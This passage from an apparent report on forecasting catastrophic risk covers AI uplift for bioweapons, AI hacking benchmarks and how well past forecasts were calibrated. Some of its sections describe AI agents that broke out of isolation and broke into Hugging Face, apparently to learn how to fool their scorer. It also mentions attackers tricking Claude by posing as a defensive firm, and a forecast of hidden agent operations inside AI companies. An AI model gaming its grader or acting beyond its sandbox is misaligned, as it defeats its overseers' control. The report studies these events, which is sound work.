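Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 forecasters for the probability that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 most accurate forecasters had a median of 0.18%, a small difference given how widely the answers varied.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change was sensible because the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028.

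The institute then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that Williams and colleagues' experts gave under a similar assumption about influenza. These forecasters evidently believe that most of the obstacles to an epidemic lie outside the laboratory skills the trial measured, since a fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubled their estimate.

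They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their risk estimates were also much closer together than in the first survey. Parry and colleagues suggest this was because the forecasters had seen the result and one another's forecasts. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, though, because they had all just learned the same surprising fact and may have relied on it too heavily.

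### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated AI's score on the virology test but overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Both errors were possible because the test leaves out steps that a beginner has to do. On the test, a virologist has already identified the problem and described it in technical language, so the model only has to pick the correct statements. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

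A beginner also has to succeed at every stage. Among participants with AI, 69%, 16% and 18% succeeded at the three core tasks. If success on each task were independent, only 2% would have completed all three. In fact 5% did, presumably because the more capable participants tended to succeed at more than one task. A modest improvement on the easiest task can hardly raise that figure while the other two remain so difficult.

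Participants' difficulties using AI explain part of the gap. Two-fifths of them never uploaded an image to the models, even though judging how an experiment looks is a large part of laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

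Bad advice explains another part. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis concentrated on a planning step that needed only a computer, where the models should have been most useful. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as passing this step. According to the notebooks, only 29 had gone on to the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them did succeed. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41%. The 29 were probably more capable than average, so the rate for the whole group might be lower, but lack of manual skill was clearly not the only obstacle.

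The first error may also have contributed to the second. The trial's forecasters answered a few months after news that o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Seeing AI beat expectations on a test may have led them to expect more of it in the laboratory too. The surveys cannot confirm this, because the institute questioned different people each time.

### Uplift on computer-based tasks

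Zhang and colleagues tested how much AI helps beginners with biology tasks that involve no laboratory work. They gave 57 people eight sets of difficult tasks, including the virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, to do long coding and design tasks with or without AI.

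AI increased beginners' success rate by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as AI making beginners 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the virology test, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while the virologists scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. These scores come mainly from the ten people who answered the written questions, and some participants already had experience in evaluating language models, so other beginners might do less well.

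This study used mostly the same models as the Active Site trial, so a difference between models cannot explain why AI helped so much with computer-based tasks and so little in the laboratory. Even in the computer-based tasks, beginners could not use all of the models' useful knowledge. On several tests, the best model working alone outscored beginners using AI, including one molecular biology test where it scored 49% and they scored 25%.

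On one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design exercise, AI made no significant difference. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so they suspect that AI helps with such tasks mainly by finding the right source. But they had accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to answer, so this result is hard to interpret.

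Zhang and colleagues also report that nearly 90% of the people using AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This does not show that the safeguards failed, since some of these people may never have asked for anything the models would refuse. It is still evidence against the experts' optimistic forecast of 0.4%, which assumed that companies had made their models resistant to misuse.

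### What the trial cannot show about newer models

The trial tested the models available in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants had little time to use either. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. SecureBio helped to create the virology test and has argued that practical know-how is a weaker barrier than people think, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but readers can check its counts against the trial's records. If SecureBio is right, the forecast of 7% success in 2026 may be too low.

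Hong and colleagues also warn against reading the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because specialised biology models released since the trial make fewer errors, beginners' skill at using AI will probably change, and developers can build easier tools on top of the models. But in some ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, since participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Nobody knows which of these opposing considerations matters more.

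In METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers argues for repeating such trials about twice a year. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, but the trial took eight weeks to run and more than a year of work by four people to set up. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology test, so the researcher thinks staff are scarcer than money. Occasional trials would show how far companies could trust the quicker tests they run on every model. The proposal works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

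### The companies' own judgments

Companies have to judge newer models largely without such trials. They publish their conclusions in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model and the risks they found. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also places Claude Opus 5 at CB-1. It thinks the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain about this.

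These ratings do not contradict the Active Site trial, even though CB-1 covers significant help to people with only basic technical training. The rated models are newer than those in the trial, and companies treat a model as dangerous partly as a precaution. METR's article urges companies to develop safeguards before there is proof of uplift, because a company that waits may have to build them in a hurry. Since the ratings are partly precautionary, a CB-1 rating is weak evidence that beginners with a 2026 model could do what those in the trial could not.

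MCNAIR criticises the evidence behind the higher threshold in its outside review of the later Claude Mythos 5.1. It knows of no automated test for CB-2 newer than May 2026, and it asks Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run more tests with human participants and commission independent assessments of the risk.

Such tests would need to involve trained scientists, because the trial and the forecasts about it concerned beginners. The FBI concluded that a professional scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked worrying biological research with Claude, and the users in all five were scientists. In its article, METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

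## Forecasts of cyberattacks and AI hacking ability

Beginners in the Active Site trial could read good advice from an AI system and still fail at the laboratory work. An AI system that can run commands on a computer can carry out its own hacking advice, so success on a hacking test should be better evidence of danger than success on a virology test. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. Their record on damage from cyberattacks is harder to judge, because the disasters officials have warned about for decades have not happened, and few forecasting questions fit the newest incidents.

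### Warnings before AI

In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life". He described attackers derailing trains loaded with dangerous chemicals, contaminating water supplies and cutting off power across large parts of the country. The writer Winn Schwartau had already warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Panetta gave no probability or deadline. His speech was partly advocacy, because he wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that had stalled that summer.

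Fourteen years later, no cyberattack has done anything like this to the United States, though parts of the story have happened separately. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. Criminals caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States in 2021 by attacking the Colonial Pipeline company. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a 2024 attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

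Panetta was therefore right that hackers could disrupt infrastructure, but attacks have so far been smaller than he warned. This may be partly because, for most of this period, only governments had the skill for a very large attack, and governments fear retaliation. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have done modest damage. Many analysts expected crippling ones when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems on the first day, but its missiles did far more harm.

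IARPA, which had funded the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, tried a more measurable approach in CAUSE (Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment), a programme that began in 2016. Defenders usually detect an attack from traces inside the victim's network. CAUSE paid teams of contractors to look for earlier signs outside it, such as talk on hacker forums, social media posts and sales of malicious software. Their software automatically issued warnings, each with a type of attack, a target and a date, and IARPA compared these with attacks that real organisations had recorded.

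Papers by the contractors report that predictions using outside signals were better than those based only on past attacks for some organisations and some types of attack, but not all. IARPA does not seem to have published an overall score. Even complete success would have shown little about forecasting new threats. A program can learn to predict malicious email from thousands of past cases, because a large company receives it every day, but there are no past cases of the attack Panetta described.

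The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ran a horizon scan to identify cybersecurity threats for 2030. Its experts collected political, economic, social and technological trends, wrote scenarios, imagined attacks within them, and rated the threats by likelihood and impact. In the 2023 list, attacks through shared software components ranked first and the abuse of AI ranked tenth. When experts rated the threats again for a 2024 update, attacks through shared software stayed first, the shortage of skilled staff rose from eighth to second, AI abuse rose one place to ninth, and two new threats entered the top ten.

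The first-place ranking soon looked deserved. In March 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of a volunteer software project to plant a backdoor in a component that many Linux systems use. ENISA had also listed large technology suppliers as single points of failure, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI's low ranking has held up much less well. The rankings probably deserve little weight anyway, because one threat moved from eighth to second in a year, and the dangers of 2030 can hardly have changed that much so quickly.

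### Britain's official forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two forecasts of how AI would affect hacking. Both use the British intelligence community's standard vocabulary for probabilities, in which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Readers can therefore roughly score these forecasts, unlike Panetta's.

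The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that over the next two years AI would almost certainly make attacks more numerous and more damaging, mainly by improving deceptive messages and research on victims. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in deception and nothing in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). It judged more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025". This was a good forecast of 2024, when the publicly known misuse was mostly fraud and phishing. The NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no breakthrough in AI during the period.

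In May 2025 the NCSC said in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the most important development would highly likely be AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws, which proved right within a year. It also thought advanced attacks were unlikely to be fully automated from start to finish before 2027, because skilled hackers would still be needed.

Whether that second forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack. By December 2026 AI agents had broken into a real company without anyone telling them to, and another AI system had taken over a realistic simulated network unaided. No criminal group or government is publicly known to have run an advanced attack with no people involved. If "unlikely" means a 30% chance, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49 if these events count and 0.09 if they do not. The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which was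 a sensible warning but almost certain to come true.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Almost three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, were cautious generalists.

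The survey's hacking question was about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The fastest human team on each task took between two minutes and 25 hours.

| Test | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
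| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on hacking. Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a high score would suggest a dangerous model and attract scrutiny, but companies did publish them.

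The survey also gave respondents a starting point that was too low. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which would have halved the error but still been ten points too low.

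The 82% also needs a small qualification. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR who came third in the survey, notes that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks and that its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them. Counting the missing task as a failure gives 80%.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. But Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, did particularly well on Cybench. They had expected fast progress everywhere, which also led two of them to overestimate progress on the AI research test.

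### Forecasting a company's risk ratings

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. At the time, the company rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Question for 2025 | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
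| Ability to act independently rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three medians that could be scored had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%. Two of them were on the right side of 50%, but three forecasts are too few to establish much.

The biological forecast also missed. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by helping an expert create a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a threat at all. Many respondents argued that AI would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that it would help non-experts, and Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had met that condition by December.

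This outcome was a judgment, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that the biological question could no longer be resolved, but Epoch AI later resolved it as "yes" by applying the old definition to a newer model. Given the results of the Active Site trial, a respondent who said "no" could have been right about how much help beginners were getting but wrong about the rating.

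The survey's cybersecurity question set too low a threshold. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, reached the medium level within months of the survey. By September 2026, OpenAI (2026) had rated its GPT-6 Astra model critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach the top level. OpenAI defines this level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. The survey did not ask about any level above medium, so it did not test whether respondents could forecast this more important change.

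### A 4% forecast and its conditions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a question about harm rather than capability. It opened on 19 December 2025 and covered disruption to critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and no such attack happened.

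A "yes" required three things. The attackers had to make substantial use of AI. A G20 government, an established security company or a similar body had to link them to a state. And the attack had to cause measurable disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million, in one of the G20's 19 member countries.

Each condition was fairly easy to meet alone. AI-written phishing messages could count as substantial use, for instance, if credible reports called the attack "AI-enabled". But together the conditions excluded most of the attacks that people worry about. Spying did not count unless it disrupted something. Nor did attacks by criminals without state ties, attacks that defenders stopped, or shutdowns that victims ordered as a precaution. The Colonial Pipeline attack would have failed on two counts, because criminals carried it out and the company itself shut down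 the pipeline.

Hypothetical numbers show how quickly the conditions reduce the probability. Suppose there was a 60% chance that some state would disrupt infrastructure in a G20 country during those six months, a 25% chance that the attackers would rely on AI and that somebody would discover and report this, and a 30% chance of a formal attribution before the deadline. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 4.5%. A forecaster could therefore be quite alarmed about state hacking and still agree with the crowd.

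The conditions on reporting matter a great deal because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the message that fooled them. Companies that sell access to AI can sometimes see misuse, but attackers who run a model on their own computers leave those companies no record. Forecasters were therefore predicting whether a public report of such an attack would appear in time.

The 4% forecast earns an excellent Brier score of 0.0016, but one question resolving "no" is weak evidence of forecasting skill. According to the question's background notes, half the respondents in one survey of infrastructure organisations had reported an AI-powered attack in the previous year. To their credit, the forecasters evidently did not let this mislead them into expecting serious disruption.

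The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. According to the report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, the UN Security Council held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, but it did not count because the meeting was scheduled. The prediction had not come true when the report's publishers assessed it ahead of the 2026 edition.

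### The attacks and tests of 2025 and 2026

Four events changed what specialists thought AI could do. The table pairs each with the nearest earlier forecast among the public ones described here.

| Event | Nearest earlier forecast | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | NCSC, May 2025: skilled hackers would automate parts of attacks but stay involved | Close match |
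| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI, February 2026: manageable hacking tasks doubling in length every 4.7 months | Far above the trend |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Cotra, around the start of 2026: 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control during the year | Different and less severe event |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated network, December 2026 | The test's designers expected it to last much longer | Too cautious |

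Anthropic disclosed the first of these in November 2025. A group that it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The State of AI Report adds that the operators tricked the model by posing as a defensive security firm, that it sometimes invented results, and that only some of the attempted break-ins succeeded. People still chose the targets and took part at important points, much as the NCSC had expected six months earlier, but the NCSC had given no probability for a campaign this automated.

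The second event was a jump in measured ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the hacking tasks an AI model can complete on its own with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year.

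Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If that model had been on the trend, a doubling time of 4.7 months would have led to about 40 minutes by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview instead completed all six of the test's longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI thinks those tasks take an expert at least eight hours. The comparison is rough because many of the task lengths are estimates, but no plausible correction would put the model on the trend.

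AISI had checked its February trend by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate did not depend on any one past model. The check could not show whether the trend would continue, and AISI itself calls the curve neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In its first official test of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that the model could not complete the range that imitates industrial equipment. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts, and completed the other range, an office network, in six of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The correct answer to a forecasting question about what "Claude Mythos Preview" could do therefore changed within weeks.

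The third event had no human attacker. In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators worked inside OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so some details may change.

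The attack surprised even its investigators. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five wrong assumptions from before the investigation, including ones about the number of agents, their cooperation and their motive. Some months earlier, Cotra had published forecasts for 2026 that gave a 10% chance of almost full automation of AI research and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. The break-in was neither, and the list of extreme outcomes had no item for a serious but containable incident, although one would expect to see that kind first.

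The closest question in the AI Digest survey was about OpenAI's rating for acting independently, to which respondents gave 65%. They were right that AI would gain the ability, but the survey had no question about whether agents would use it against a real company. Cotra has since written that AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This forecast has a date, but a successful hidden operation would be hard to observe.

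The fourth event was a test that AISI had designed to be much harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI staff had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

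AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, so the result does not mean that an OpenAI customer could do the same to a well-run company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges on real systems and 39% of its hard ones, but none in the "elite" category. The NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their defences immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

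AISI's staff underestimated the models, even though they had recent data on the models' progress and, having designed the test, were well placed to forecast how long it would last. The agency had also planned to add active defenders to its tests, which would remove one of the largest differences from real attacks. Until it does, these results can't be used to estimate how much a competent security team reduces an AI attacker's chances.

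### Splitting an attack into steps

An AI's high score on a hacking test has to be turned into an estimate of harm before a government or company can weigh that harm against the cost of prevention. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for nine types of attack, from simple email fraud to spying by leading states. They estimated the yearly loss from each type with and without AI. They borrowed the general method from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers break an accident down into the failures that would have to occur for it to happen.

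Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues' worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. They estimated what each factor would be without AI from police reports, security companies' data and past cases, and had a specialist check the estimates.

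Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups each make 20 attempted attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $20 million. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups by 30%, attempts per group by 20%, the success rate from 5% to 7%, and the cost per success by 10%. The loss rises to about $48 million, 2.4 times as much, even though no single factor rises by more than 40%.

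Murray and colleagues calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that hackers pursue during an attack, such as getting in and avoiding detection. They kept only the steps whose failure would ruin the attack, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every one. With five steps and a 55% chance at each, an attempt succeeds about 5% of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 59% raises the total to about 7%.

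To connect these factors to AI test scores, Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and five from BountyBench, which uses flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor if AI could do a given task and everything easier. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks each, and gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each one. Like the bioengineering panels, the experts used the IDEA protocol, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion led by superforecasters in between. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total loss.

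This takes weeks or months of experts' time, and only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight types of attack, Murray and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different imaginary experts. On the ransomware example, which has both kinds of estimate, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total loss than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

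The AI's estimates implied a higher risk in seven of the nine types of attack when attackers used the best models of autumn 2025. They implied a lower risk for ransomware against large companies and spying by leading states, which seems odd, since attackers can stop using AI if it hinders them. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the AI's prediction that current tools would cause delays and mistakes, and partly to a flaw in its answers. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, while the AI often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges. The researchers calculated averages as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. A best guess of 10 gives an average of 23.5 with a range from 1 to 100, but 10 with a range from 5 to 15, so the estimated risk can halve even if the best guess stays the same.

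The human experts' estimates also had problems. Experts who judge their uncertainty well should give wider ranges when they are far from the group's view, but the correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Experts also disagreed more about quantities as the test task got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. Murray and colleagues say that the results are not forecasts and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

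Test scores also outpaced the analysis. The setting for current AI assumed a score of 55% on Cybench, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of December 2025, the month the work appeared. The researchers had prepared for this by including a second setting, in which AI can do every task on both tests. The estimated risk was higher in that setting, though the human experts were less sure of it.

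Splitting an attack into steps is useful mainly because critics can identify the number they disagree with. It also helps show what would reduce the risk. But the calculations leave out improvements in defence, and defenders have AI too. A panel of specialists convened by the National Academies expected AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later, according to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). The panel did not say when the advantage might shift to defenders, and a risk model for any year after 2026 would need that date.

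All nine types of attack also begin with a human attacker who wants money, information or disruption. The break-in at Hugging Face began with software agents trying to pass a test, so it fits none of them. Adding a tenth type would be difficult, because the calculation starts from the number of attackers and how often they try, and before July 2026 nobody had a case they could use to estimate either.

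## What the cases share, and calibration for unprecedented events

Later events allow at least a partial check on what people expected in each of the seven cases. The table gives typical forecasts from each and the direction in which they missed.

| Case | Method | Kind of question | Typical forecast | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty terrorism | Expert survey, commission, bet | Event | 20% chance each of a nuclear and a major biological attack within ten years | Neither | Probably too high |
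| Pandemics | Scenario exercises | What would fail in a pandemic | Mask shortages, confusion over who leads, no vaccine in the first year | Shortages and confusion, but a vaccine within the year | Right on weaknesses, too gloomy on vaccines |
| Biological engineering | Horizon scans | Capability and misuse | Protein design within five years, pandemic vaccine platforms after ten, several kinds of misuse | Protein design on time, vaccines in four years, little misuse | Mixed on technology, too high on misuse |
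| Growth and misuse of AI | Scenarios | Capability and misuse | A score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high on early scores, too low on AI's effect on research by late 2026 |
| Existential risk | Forecasting tournament | Capability and event | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) for AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | It happened | Too low on AI, unknown for 2100 |
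| AI and biological weapons | Expert surveys | Capability and uplift | AI level with the best virologists after 2030; 27% success for beginners using AI in a laboratory | April 2025; 5% | Too low on the test, too high on uplift |
| Cyberattacks | Official forecasts, survey, forecasting crowd | Capability and event | 62% on a hacking test; 4% chance of a disruptive state attack using AI | 82%; no attack | Too low on the test, no clear error on the attack |

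### Capability forecasts and attack forecasts

The table suggests that people have recently underestimated what AI can do and have long overestimated how often attackers would strike. Both findings are less certain than they look.

Several groups underestimated AI: the tournament's participants on mathematics, the biosecurity experts on virology, the AI Digest respondents on hacking, and AISI's staff on how long their hardest network would last against AI attacks. But the same wave of progress in language models produced all four surprises, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The *AI 2027* team and the AI Digest respondents, however, both expected higher scores than AI achieved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and the AI Digest median was almost exact on two other tests. The biggest overestimate was of how much AI would help beginners in the Active Site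 laboratory. People have therefore underestimated AI mainly on tests that it takes alone.

The tournament's participants expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as the machines actually did, so they don't underestimate technology in general.

Attack forecasts are harder to judge, because a sound forecast of a rare event usually looks too high afterwards. If a panel gives an attack a 20% chance and the true chance is 20%, no attack follows four times out of five, and the panel looks alarmist each time. The best evidence against Lugar's respondents is therefore their forecast of new nuclear states, where they could have counted past cases. Not every attack forecast was too high. The RAND crowd gave 4% to an attack that did not happen, and Britain's NCSC rightly expected AI to increase fraud. None of the forecasts in the seven cases anticipated the unusual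 2026 cyber break-in at Hugging Face, so if it counts, it is a case of underestimation.

A reader could reasonably correct for the pattern by raising forecasts of next year's test scores. Lowering forecasts of attacks is riskier, because the record of few attacks comes almost entirely from years when AI could give attackers little help.

### The statistics of small probabilities

Good calibration on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of 1% or 0.1% are reliable. IARPA left very unlikely events out of its forecasting tournament. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of training and selection to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They also concede that nobody has tested superforecasters on extreme risks.

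Testing such low probabilities would take a great many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a long list of unrelated events and none of them happens. By convention, statisticians reject a probability if it would produce so extreme a result less than 5% of the time. The chance that none of *n* such events happens is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. For a probability of 0.1%, *n* has to reach 2,995. Showing that a class of risks is rarer than 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 comparable questions on which nothing happened. The IARPA contest had just over 500 questions in four years.

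Evidence that a forecast is too low can arrive much faster. If a forecaster says 0.1% every time and one of the first 50 events happens, the forecasts are already doubtful, because the chance of that would be less than 5% if they were accurate. When the event is a catastrophe, the correction comes too late to be useful.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to care about such differences. If the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected cost is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 50.9% for a fair coin toss costs the same. The logarithmic score is stricter, because it charges the forecaster the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The expected cost of saying 0.1% instead of 1% is then

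0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is the unit of a score in natural logarithms. That is as bad as saying 58% for the coin toss.

A stricter score penalises errors more heavily but adds no information about which forecaster is better. Suppose a tournament has 100 unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 1%, and an accurate forecaster always says 1% while a complacent one always says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the complacent forecaster wins on both scores. If at least one happens, the accurate forecaster wins on both, so the better forecaster wins 63% of the time whichever score the organisers use.

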